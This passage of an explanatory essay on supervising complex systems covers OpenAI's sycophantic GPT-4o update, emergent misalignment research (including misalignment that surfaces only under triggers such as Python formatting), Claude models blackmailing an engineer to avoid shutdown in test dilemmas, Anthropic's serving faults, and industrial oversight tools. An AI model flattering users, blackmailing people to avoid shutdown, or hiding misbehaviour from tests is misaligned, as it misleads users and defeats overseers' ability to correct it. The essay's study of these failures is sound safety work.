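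OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update combined changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

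A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an answer's score is

score = (1 − w)·m + w·u

where m is the main signal, u is user approval and w is the weight on approval. A frank answer has m = 0.8 and u = 0.5, while a flattering one has m = 0.6 and u = 0.9. The frank answer scores higher as long as w is below one third. Now suppose that w starts at zero and two separate changes each raise it by 0.2. With either change alone, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. With both, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. A developer who tested the changes one at a time would have found nothing wrong.

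Before the release, OpenAI used standard sets of test questions to measure abilities such as maths, coding and chat. Its safety tests dealt mostly with harm that malicious users might cause. Expert testers talked to the model. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI looked at their ratings, their preferences between answers and how they used it.

The evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of these impressions alone, but decided to release it.

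The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff monitored early use, and by Sunday they saw that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version. The restoration took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then committed to blocking releases over problems with honesty, reliability or personality, even when A/B tests look good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its release checks, planned an optional trial phase for some updates and promised to give hands-on testing more weight. In its first account, OpenAI had also promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily when using feedback.

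### Human errors and missing measurements

The mistake OpenAI described in the first account resembles the neglect of delayed effects. The company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user may give a thumbs-up to praise for a bad plan and regret the plan months later, but the rating records only the user's initial enjoyment.

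The behaviour that the changes produced together is a clear example of a side effect in a system of linked parts. OpenAI tested the finished combination, so the developers had not simply forgotten that the changes could interact, but their tests did not measure that behaviour.

The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of approval that the new reward signal had trained the model to seek, so good ratings were poor evidence that the model was seeking approval in an acceptable way. Operators at Three Mile Island had a similar problem when the pressuriser level stopped being a good guide to the water in the system just when they most needed one.

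OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, even though it had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. It was also researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not made any of this work part of its release checks.

The decision to overrule the testers is harder to judge because OpenAI did not report how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates. The company had released four other major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the previous year. If testers had often felt uneasy about harmless updates, their warning was weak evidence at the time. OpenAI called the decision "the wrong call", and it looks like a case of trusting the most visible numbers over a vague warning.

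Staff watched the results of the update, recognised the problem within three days of the first release and reversed the change, so the update was not a ballistic action. However, both accounts come from OpenAI, which described its analysis of the causes as an early assessment.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

The sycophantic answers had an obvious connection to the user ratings in training, but in 2025 Betley and colleagues found a side effect with a much less obvious connection to its cause. They fine-tuned a finished model, which means they trained it further on a smaller set of examples, in this case 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each with an answer containing a security flaw. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not mention the flaws.

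GPT-4o learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and offered dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Two comparison models showed no such broad change. One was trained on secure code, and the other on insecure code that users had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching.

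The often-quoted rate of 20 per cent comes from eight questions that the researchers selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6 per cent on 48 questions the researchers had chosen in advance. Even the lower figure is remarkable for training that contained only code.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training models on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. The researchers found a pattern of activity inside the models that they linked to a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave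 better. Training on bad advice may therefore teach a model to act like the kind of character who would give it.

The effect does not appear in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 freely available models they tested showed it in both training runs. Both had more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers some support for a link with size. It reports a decline in all four model families tested, and the two whose size is public also have more than 200 billion parameters.

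Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of each model during training, which lasted about 40 steps. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 per cent of the coding task by step 8 and was not measurably more misaligned than a model trained on secure code. Its behaviour then deteriorated sharply. Across the seven affected runs, models had learned an average of 93 per cent of the task before misalignment appeared. A developer who watched only the coding score would have seen no reason to stop.

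### Tests that miss the condition

Developers who find emergent misalignment can try to remove it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues report that training on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress it fully on their test. Mixing harmless examples into the original training also helps. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that such remedies can hide the problem from the usual tests without removing it.

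They fine-tuned GPT-4o and a later model, GPT-4.1, on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. They then asked each model the eight usual questions, both plainly and with an instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python text. The instruction did not ask for anything harmful.

| Model | Insecure code in training | Misaligned answers, plain question | Misaligned answers, Python format |
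|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

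The original comparison with requested insecure code also proved less reassuring. When the question came with a note about preparing class materials, GPT-4.1 models trained on that code gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time, compared with 0.3 per cent for GPT-4o.

More harmless training after the insecure code worked better than mixing. After 10,000 such examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to only 0.41 per cent of the questions in Python format. This is a large improvement, though it leaves a fault that a small test could easily miss. If a fault appears in a share p of answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in n answers is

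1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each answer has a probability p = 0.0041 of showing a fault, a developer has about a 34 per cent chance of seeing the fault in 100 answers and a 96 per cent chance in 800. A larger test therefore helps with rare faults. It helps much less when no question contains the condition that triggers the fault, because p is then close to zero.

A single overall rate can also hide which behaviour has changed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) proposes measuring eight kinds of behaviour separately, because two models with the same rate on the usual eight questions can misbehave in different ways. A developer who compares only the overall rate before and after a correction could replace one problem with another without noticing.

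### Training on cases like the test

Developers can also make a test less informative by training on it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Claude 4 models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers came to think this was largely because nearly all the safety training had consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools to act with.

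Developers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of dilemmas resembling those in a test that covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. In the training answers, the model did not take the unethical option. The developers then tried answers that also explained the model's values. Finally, they used a different kind of example, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice.

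| Training examples | Amount of text | Misaligned behaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

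Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test improved the test result but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The benefit of training on the advice examples did extend to the audits, and this training produced the best overall result for misaligned behaviour in an older version of them. Kutasov and colleagues call training on examples close to the test risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

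The advice examples may have worked for more than one reason. Claude Sonnet 4 had rewritten each answer to follow Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no such training. Using examples unlike the test was therefore not enough by itself, and the quality of the answers mattered a great deal.

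Documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs behaving well, also reduced the rate of blackmail, from 65 to 19 per cent, although none of the stories targeted the blackmail test. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety exercises helped less, but it still brought an improvement even though the model never needed the tools. Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, mostly smaller ones, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that the methods may work less well on more capable models.

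A later assessment from the same company, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), is less optimistic. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team studies what happens inside the models, and one of its aims is now to predict how training will affect their behaviour.

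In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer audits and on larger models, but all ten problems already had public tests. The results suggest that developers can make a correction work beyond the conditions it was developed in when they have a way to measure the problem, which OpenAI's release checks lacked for sycophancy.

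The effect of a correction also depends on the model's earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents that described different intended values, then gave both the same fine-tuning. The models generalised differently. As with the xenon in a reactor, a developer who knows only the latest change may be unable to predict its effect.

### Faults that took weeks to find

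Changes to the computers and software that run a model can unintentionally alter its behaviour. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Began | Main corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | 5 August | 4 September |
| A wrong setting put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or errors into code | 25 August | 2 September |
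| A software fault sometimes discarded the most likely next word | 25 or 26 August | 4 and 12 September |

The first fault initially affected only 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed work among its servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Two days later, the fault affected 16 per cent of requests in the worst hour. Anthropic deployed a correction 30 days after the fault began, and the correction took longer to reach every platform.

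Users began to complain in early August, but their complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some people had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic did not investigate until late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

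Anthropic's evaluations did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A standard test could also have revealed little at first. As a rough calculation, suppose a model normally answers 80 per cent of 500 test questions correctly, and 0.8 per cent of the questions, or four, go to the wrong server. Even if the model gets all four wrong, its expected score falls by only about 0.6 percentage points. Chance alone typically moves the score by √(0.8 · 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 points.

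Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in which the faults occurred, which protected users but slowed the investigation. Anthropic also had no clear way to link complaints to particular changes. When complaints rose steeply on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect the rise to the server change made that day. They knew about both, so this part of the delay seems to have come more from human error than from a lack of data.

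The third fault involved a workaround that engineers had added in December 2024 for a problem in how the model chose the next word. In August 2025 they corrected what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a deeper fault. That fault then began to affect answers. The MORO team had similarly removed limits on the herd with its wells and insecticide, but unlike that team, the engineers had good reason to think the workaround was no longer necessary.

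Anthropic then developed more sensitive evaluations and decided to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. The following spring, users of Claude Code, its programming agent, again complained for weeks before the company had fixed everything. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic reduced how much the agent reasoned by default because some users were waiting too long for answers. In internal tests, the change had made results only slightly worse on most tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. Users soon found the agent less intelligent, but Anthropic did not reverse the change until 7 April.

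Two more changes followed while the first was still in place or had only just ended. One, on 26 March, was supposed to clear the agent's older reasoning just once, after an hour of inactivity. Because of a fault, it cleared the reasoning every turn, which made Claude "seem forgetful and repetitive", in the company's words (quoted in Willison, 2026). The other, on 16 April, instructed the agent to write less, which reduced the quality of its code. Anthropic reports that the changes affected different users at different times, so the overall decline looked broad and inconsistent. At first, the company did not reproduce the faults in its own use of the product or in its evaluations.

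The new evaluations introduced after the 2025 faults had evidently not solved the problem of tracing complaints to specific changes. A company that makes several changes within a few weeks can't easily tell which of them had the effect, just like a participant who adjusts the poison and the fertiliser in one step.

### What a careful developer could have known

Many of these failures may come from gaps in knowledge that any careful supervisor would have had. OpenAI argues that "we can't predict every issue" and that real use reveals problems that tests miss. Before Betley and colleagues published their results, a developer had little reason to ask a model trained on insecure code about its wishes for humanity. Nobody could have looked up the fault behind Anthropic's workaround, because the workaround had concealed it.

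The objection is strong where the necessary information did not exist or would have been very hard to obtain, but weaker where developers already had it or could easily have obtained it. In two cases, developers could have checked for problems without predicting exactly what would go wrong. OpenAI knew that sycophancy was a risk and could have tested for it. Anthropic had a record of its server change and could have compared the date with the rise in complaints.

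What counts as careful supervision also depends on what is known about side effects. Emergent misalignment was a surprise in early 2025, but a developer who fine-tunes a large model on flawed answers today has good reason to ask it unrelated questions, including some that resemble the training examples. Some of these effects may be partly predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal response to test questions before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

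None of this evidence shows how developers reason when they decide, because the experiments on emergent misalignment and on Claude's training measured models, and the companies' accounts describe decisions in retrospect. These accounts also have the outcome sampling problem that Dörner and Güss saw in accident reports. Companies explain in detail the updates that went wrong, but seldom the ones where someone ignored a similar warning and nothing happened.

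## Displays, forecasts and records that show what supervisors miss

A chart showing Anthropic's server change and users' complaints on the same timeline might have helped the company's staff connect the two sooner. Designers of control rooms and cockpits have long tried to help operators this way, by displaying what people tend to fail to consider.

### Running a model ahead of the process

A predictive display shows where a process is heading as well as where it is now. *Advanced Display Concepts in Nuclear Control Rooms*, by Clark, Banks and colleagues, describes a computer model of a plant that runs much faster than the plant. The model takes its starting values from the plant's instruments, calculates the effects of an assumed control action and draws the result as a curve. It then restarts from new readings. A model that runs at 500 times real speed and restarts 50 times a second can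 look ten seconds ahead. Operators can also try an action on the model and apply it to the plant only when the curve looks right.

Simpler displays have no model of the plant and merely extend the current trend:

x(t + h) ≈ x(t) + h·x′(t) + ½·h²·x″(t)

Here x is the reading, h is how far ahead the display forecasts, x′ is the rate of change of x, and x″ is the rate of change of x′.

The cold-storage depot shows how much the choice matters. Take the manager who set the dial correctly to −1.33 and left it alone. At the third reading the depot is at 3.3°C, just below the target of 4°C, and has cooled by 2.6 degrees since the reading before. Three displays would now forecast these temperatures:

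| Forecast made at reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 6 | Reading 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest fall extended in a straight line | 0.7 | −4.4 | −12.2 |
| Model that leaves out the delay | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Model that includes the delay | 1.0 | −0.3 | 3.1 |

The last row shows what actually happens. Seeing it would reassure the manager that the dial is set correctly and the dip will pass, which is hard to believe while the temperature is falling. The straight-line forecast would probably lead the manager to turn the dial back up. The model without the delay predicts a smooth approach to the target, but one reading later the depot is 2.6 degrees colder than forecast.

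All three forecasts would look equally precise on a screen. This is the main risk of predictive displays, because a wrong model can make a mistaken belief look like a measurement. One safeguard is to leave old forecasts on the screen beside what actually happened, so that supervisors can spot a bad model early.

Clark and colleagues wrote that the nuclear industry had not adopted such displays partly because knowledge of how plants behave was incomplete. Each plant would also need its own model, and a model of an intact plant is wrong as soon as something breaks. At Three Mile Island, the operators wrongly believed that a relief valve was closed. A model built on the same assumption would have supported that belief, although a growing gap between its forecasts and the instrument readings might have made them doubt it.

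The best results come from systems with short, known delays and familiar physics. *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* reports an experiment by Brudnak on steering a ground vehicle remotely. A half-second delay cut speed by 30 per cent and increased deviation from the path by 148 per cent. A predictive display then raised speed by 29 per cent and reduced deviation by 35 per cent, so drivers were nearly as fast as they were without the delay but still strayed about 60 per cent further from the path.

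An accurate forecast can also fail to help. Trujillo (1994), in *Effects of Historical and Predictive Information*, asked 18 airline pilots to watch a dial for five or ten seconds and estimate when the pointer would reach an alert range. One version of the dial marked the value five seconds earlier, another marked the value five seconds later, and a third had no marker. The forecast was always exactly right, but neither marker improved the pilots' estimates. They were wrong by an average of 13 seconds when the pointer moved at a constant rate and by 26 seconds when it sped up and then slowed down. The alerts were 20 to 80 seconds away, so the pilots still had to estimate most of the pointer's movement themselves. They said they preferred the display with the forecast, which suggests that users' preferences are not a reliable measure of whether a display helps them.

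### Showing what is already on its way

Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, tested whether players of the beer distribution game would do better if they could see one another's stocks. To remove a common reason for overordering, they told all 44 business students in the first experiment that customers would order between zero and eight cases each week, with every number equally likely. In theory, each player should then pass on the orders received, and orders should vary no more at the factory than at the shop.

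In 82 per cent of the links between neighbouring players, the upstream player's orders varied more than the downstream player's. An extra case in stock reduced a player's next order by 0.24 cases on average, and an extra case on order reduced it by only 0.03. Each should have reduced it by one full case. An informal version of the game with 16 logistics professionals produced similar figures.

In the second experiment, another 44 students also saw a bar chart of all four players' stocks and backlogs, updated every week. The table shows how much orders varied, measured by their variance:

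| Player | Without the chart | With the chart | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 10.7 | 10.1 | 6% |
| Wholesaler | 18.6 | 17.0 | 9% |
| Distributor | 47.8 | 23.2 | 52% |
| Manufacturer | 58.0 | 36.4 | 37% |

Even with the chart, 42 of the 44 players gave the supply line less weight than their stock. Croson and Donohue suggest that the chart helped by letting a manufacturer who receives a large order see whether the firms further down the chain are really short of beer, and so avoid overreacting. They conclude that companies should first share information from the end of the chain nearest the customer.

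The evidence that the upper end benefits more is weaker than it looks in the table. The reduction was statistically significant for distributors and manufacturers together but not for retailers and wholesalers, which does not establish that the two reductions differ. The chart also left out goods in transit, so it showed only part of each player's supply line. Even a complete display might not be enough. The screen in Sterman's machinery game always showed undelivered orders, and most participants still did badly.

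### The tower at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), operators had overfilled a 52-metre distillation tower while restarting it after maintenance.

The tower's level gauge covered only about 1.5 metres near the bottom. The written procedure called for a reading of 50 per cent, but operators usually filled the tower further. The level tended to drop during a restart, and losing the flow from the bottom could shut down the furnace. During the night they filled the tower until the gauge read 99 per cent. The liquid was 4 metres deep, above the top of the gauge's range. One high-level alarm sounded, and a second, independent one failed.

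At 9:51 a.m. the day operator resumed pumping liquid into the tower with the outlet valve closed. He had understood from hurried spoken instructions that the storage tanks for this product were full.

| Time | Gauge reading | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 93% | 20 m |
| 11:50 | 88% | 30 m |
| 12:42 | 80% | 43 m |
| 13:04 | 78% | 48 m |

The gauge was miscalibrated, and its reading fell slowly, as the operator expected it to while the tower warmed up. No one could check the level by eye because the viewing glass had been too dirty to read for years.

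The flows could have exposed the error. At 10:10, liquid was entering at 20,000 barrels a day, while the outflow reading was 4,100. That reading was false too, as probably nothing was leaving. But the two figures were on different screens, and the control system did not calculate the difference:

(20,000 − 4,100) / 24 ≈ 660 barrels an hour

If the inflow stayed about the same, a running balance would have shown some 2,000 extra barrels in the tower after three hours, even using the false outflow reading. The gauge showed the level falling. This contradiction would have given the operator a reason to ask which instrument was wrong.

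He told investigators that he knew the valve was shut, so he had the essential facts. The Board found that the separate screens made the imbalance less obvious and that the procedure neither required a balance nor included instructions for calculating one. The British safety regulator had already recommended overview screens with such balances, where appropriate, after explosions at a Texaco plant in Milford Haven in 1994.

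A balance of inflow and outflow would have helped least at the end, when the amount of liquid in the tower was falling but its level was rising. The operator began opening the outlet at 12:42, liquid began to flow out at 12:59, and by 13:04 more was leaving than entering. But the hot outgoing liquid passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the incoming liquid. The contents of the tower expanded and began to boil, and at 13:14 they overflowed.

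A better screen would not have removed the other causes either. Supervisors had put off repairing the gauge and had stopped the alarm checks for lack of time. When the experienced day supervisor left for a family emergency at 10:47, nobody with comparable knowledge took over.

### Drawing the balance

Ecological interface design, developed by Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen, bases the display on physical balances and limits. A conventional screen shows a diagram of pipes and tanks with a number beside each. An ecological one might show inflow and outflow as two bars joined by a line, with the measured level next to them. A sloping line means the tank should be filling or emptying. If the level moves the other way, there is a leak or a faulty instrument.

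Ecological displays should help most with faults that nobody foresaw, because matter and energy have to balance no matter what has gone wrong. In a full-scale simulator study, licensed nuclear operators did markedly better with ecological displays than with conventional diagrams when monitoring for unanticipated events. The displays made no difference in other types of task.

The same idea applies to side effects in slower systems. A display comparing how much grass grows each year with how much the cattle eat would have warned the MORO team about its wells before the pasture was bare. But designers can only show side effects they know about, and a display that omitted the grass would make the growing herd look like a complete success.

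### Trends, logs and handovers

A trend display plots a reading over time, so an operator can see whether a reactor's xenon is rising or falling, if there is a measurement to plot. Parush, Shtub and Shavit (2001) found in *The Application of Project Control Techniques to Process Control* that operators of a simulated power plant responded to faults faster when they had information over time, with or without a forecast.

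People may not look at trend displays even when they have them. Most hospital patient monitors can show trends, but *Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine* cites a report that critical-care staff seldom used this function. One trend-only display in that review made users estimate the current value from the scale, which is inconvenient when they need that value.

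A trend display is also only as accurate as its instrument. At Texas City, it would have shown the reading falling steadily for three hours, which would have strengthened the operator's mistaken belief. Many people misread graphs of flows, as the department-store task showed, so plotting the accumulated amount is safer.

Instruments do not record some of a system's history, so operators have to learn it from other people. The night operator who filled the tower left about an hour before the end of his shift and did not mark which steps of the procedure he had completed. The log entry read, "Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with." ("Raff" is raffinate, the liquid in the tower.) The day operator took this to mean that only the tower contained liquid, although the pipes and heat exchangers were also full. He knew from experience that the tower level dropped when the pumps filled this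 equipment, but because it was already full, part of his reason for expecting a drop no longer applied.

A more useful entry would have given the amount of liquid, where it had gone, the valve positions and the steps still to do. Where effects take hours to arrive, a handover should also list the corrections that have not yet taken effect, so the next supervisor knows about them. A decision log can add what each correction should achieve and by when, so that later readers can compare this with the result.

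### Results, explanations and rules

Decision-support experiments compare different kinds of help in the same simulation. Outcome feedback shows people the results of their past decisions. Cognitive feedback shows how the system's variables behave and relate to one another. Feedforward is guidance given in advance, such as training or a rule for making decisions.

In *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments*, Sengupta and Abdel-Hamid (1993) had participants manage simulated software projects. Those who received cognitive feedback, mainly graphs of important variables over time, did best, followed by those who had an hour of training beforehand. Those who saw only results did poorly and tended to change their decisions back and forth.

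This ranking does not hold in every study. In *In Search of Theories of Dynamic Decision Making*, Hsiao and Richardson reviewed 33 studies published between 1978 and 1997. Decision rules improved performance in nearly all the tests of them, while explanations of how a system worked had mixed results. In one experiment by Maxwell, rules helped more than explanations, roughly the reverse of Sengupta and Abdel-Hamid's result. Telling people in advance that effects would be delayed did not help in an experiment by Brehmer, though two other studies found that explaining how the delay worked did help. Hsiao and Richardson counted 60 hypotheses but only 153 tests, an average of fewer than three tests per hypothesis.

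Several researchers tried to help players of Sterman's machinery game. Bois, in *Decision Support Within Complex Systems*, describes a redesigned screen by Richardson and Rohrbaugh that gave players more of the relevant figures. Half of the players improved and half did worse. A later redesign by Howie, Vicente and colleagues also had mixed results, although they concluded that better presentation improved scores.

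Bois himself gave some of his 150 student volunteers a card with a rule:

order = 2 · (machinery wearing out) + ½ · (shortfall in capacity) − (machinery already on order)

If 50 units wear out, capacity is 60 units short and 110 units are already on order, the player should order twice the first figure plus half the second minus the third, or 100 + 30 − 110 = 20 units. Subtracting the units on order makes the player count the whole supply line. Some participants also worked through a new tutorial on how supply and demand balance in the game.

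Both aids improved the average score over two games, but the improvement came from the roughly half of participants who strongly agreed afterwards that they had done their best. Neither aid had a measurable effect on the others. Some people threw the card away or stopped using it partway through. Following the rule exactly would have given a score of 67, where lower is better, but the typical score across all groups was about 550.

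Bois concludes that a lack of motivation can hide the benefit of an aid. This is plausible, but participants rated their effort after seeing their scores, and a bad score may have made them less willing to say they had done their best. Bois also excluded the 12 participants with the worst scores, and settled on this one question only after several analyses, having judged the survey's other questions ambiguous or poor predictors of effort. Researchers need to repeat the study and measure motivation beforehand.

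*Cognitive Support for Real-Time Dynamic Decision Making* (Lerch and Harter, 2001) reports that some kinds of support made performance worse. When a system keeps changing while people decide, monitoring it and choosing what to do compete for their attention, and reading advice takes up more of it. In *Feedback Design for the Control of a Dynamic Multitasking System*, Neth, Khemlani and Gray (2008) found that people performed better with feedback that responded to local changes than with an overall score. Some of Bois's participants became so preoccupied with their score that they neglected the balance between supply and demand, which determined that score.

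### Records for people who supervise AI

The AI failures described earlier suggest four records that could do for AI what balances and trend charts do for a plant:

| Record | Case in which it might have helped | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of an agent's trajectory | The agent that stayed in the wrong folder at step 2 | It may repeat the agent's mistaken belief |
| List of files, accounts and settings changed | The agent that renamed its account "Alex Turner" | It shows what changed, but not whether the change matters |
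| Trends across releases, marked with the date of every change | The server change and the rise in complaints on 29 August 2025 | Changes made close together remain hard to separate |
| Comparison group kept on the old model | Effects of a new model that build up over weeks | Faults in shared servers affect both groups |

A list of changes has an advantage over a summary because it can come from the computer's records, without relying on the agent's account of its work. For the website built in the wrong place, a line reading "new files in /app: 12; new files in the repository: 0" would have been enough to reveal the mistake. Showing these two figures together is like showing inflow and outflow on one screen. A summary is more useful if each statement links to the command and output that support it, so that supervisors can check any they doubt.

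A comparison group deals with a problem that no trend chart can solve. Complaints may rise because the model is worse, or because users have started to give it harder work. If some users stay on the old model, harder work should affect both groups, and the difference between them reflects the change. The groups have to be large, however. Suppose 1 per cent of users complain about the old model each week and 1.2 per cent about the new one. With n users in each group, chance typically moves the difference by

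√[(0.01 · 0.99 + 0.012 · 0.988) / n]

With 5,000 users per group, this is about 0.2 percentage points, as large as the effect. With 50,000, it is about 0.07 points, small enough for the effect to be clearly visible.

A company can detect delayed harm with a comparison group only if it keeps the group long enough and measures more than immediate approval. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o relied partly on immediate approval.

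The argument for the four records rests on past failures, which can't show how many errors a supervisor would catch by using the records. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked people who would do the work to design screens for it. Experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, and then sketched their designs on paper. Many had tried to check every answer one by one, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They wanted to know what the AI was good and bad at so that they could decide where to look. The workshops did not measure whether any of the design ideas helped people find more errors.

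Companies may also use an AI model to write the summaries or forecasts, but the model can make the same errors it is supposed to catch. In the simulated vending business, AI models misread delivery schedules and forgot orders, much as people neglect the supply line. Before relying on a model, a company can test it on problems with known answers, such as the department store problem with new numbers or the cold store problem with a different delay. Calculating the balances doesn't require an AI model, because an ordinary program can subtract outflow from inflow and add up what is on order.

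## Reviews, stopping rules and training

Supervisors can have the right information and still not use it. The CHOCO FINE team whose market research counted against its advertising did not change the advertising. Some remedies therefore try to change the supervisors' routine, for instance by having them look for possible problems before they act or review the results afterwards.

### Assuming the plan has failed

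In a premortem, a team assumes that its plan has already failed and works out why. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes the steps. Once everyone knows the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. For the next few minutes, each person writes down every reason they can think of, especially those they would normally be too polite to mention. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time, starting with the project manager, until all the reasons are on record. Afterwards, the project manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan. According to the Public Health Foundation's *Pre-Mortem Analysis*, the exercise takes about an hour and needs a strong facilitator.

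One of Klein's examples comes from a project to supply algorithms to military air-campaign planners. A team member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out in the premortem that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut, but had been reluctant to mention it. If Dörner and Güss are right that people avoid bad news to protect their feeling of competence, a premortem should make people more willing to raise problems, because finding a flaw becomes a way to show competence.

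The evidence for the premortem is weaker than its popularity suggests. Klein cites a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington as showing that people are 30 per cent better at identifying the reasons for future outcomes if they imagine the event has already happened. Collins points out in *The premortem* that the study counted the reasons people gave but did not assess their quality.

Collins also describes a more relevant experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, with 101 experienced programme managers and engineers. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. An expert panel judged the results. Compared with brainstorming teams, premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and they were better at spotting the rare, serious problems that the real project had missed.

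In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) asked 53 students to assess a university's plan for responding to a possible security breach. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence in it than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. A second experiment found no reliable difference between groups and individuals, so a supervisor working alone may benefit too.

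Lower confidence is useful only if it leads to a better plan. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 people predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. The premortem made them less overconfident, but they tended to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck. They were also no more likely to act to improve their results. They worked alone and had no shared plan to revise, which may be why the torpedo teams did better.

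A premortem for supervisors should therefore include questions about their own actions. The worksheet in MITRE's *Premortem Tool* (2018) includes "What did we do to cause us to fail?", along with questions about what new problems emerged and when the team realised it had failed. The last two direct attention to side effects and delays, which people could easily leave out of a general list of reasons for failure.

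### Going over what happened

The US Army developed the after-action review in the 1970s to help soldiers learn from successes as well as mistakes, according to Wharton Executive Education's *After-Action Reviews* (2021). The team usually asks what it expected, what happened, why the two differed and what to change next time. Reviewing successes would have helped the CHOCO FINE team that raised the price of its bitter chocolate without asking why people were buying it.

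In a 2013 meta-analysis, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined the results of 46 samples, with 2,136 people in total. They counted a review, also called a debrief, only if participants worked out the lessons themselves, the aim was to learn and not to judge anyone, the discussion concerned a specific event, and the information came from more than one source, such as several team members or a video. These criteria excluded keeping a diary.

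The average effect was d = 0.67, where

d = (average score with reviews − average score without) / standard deviation

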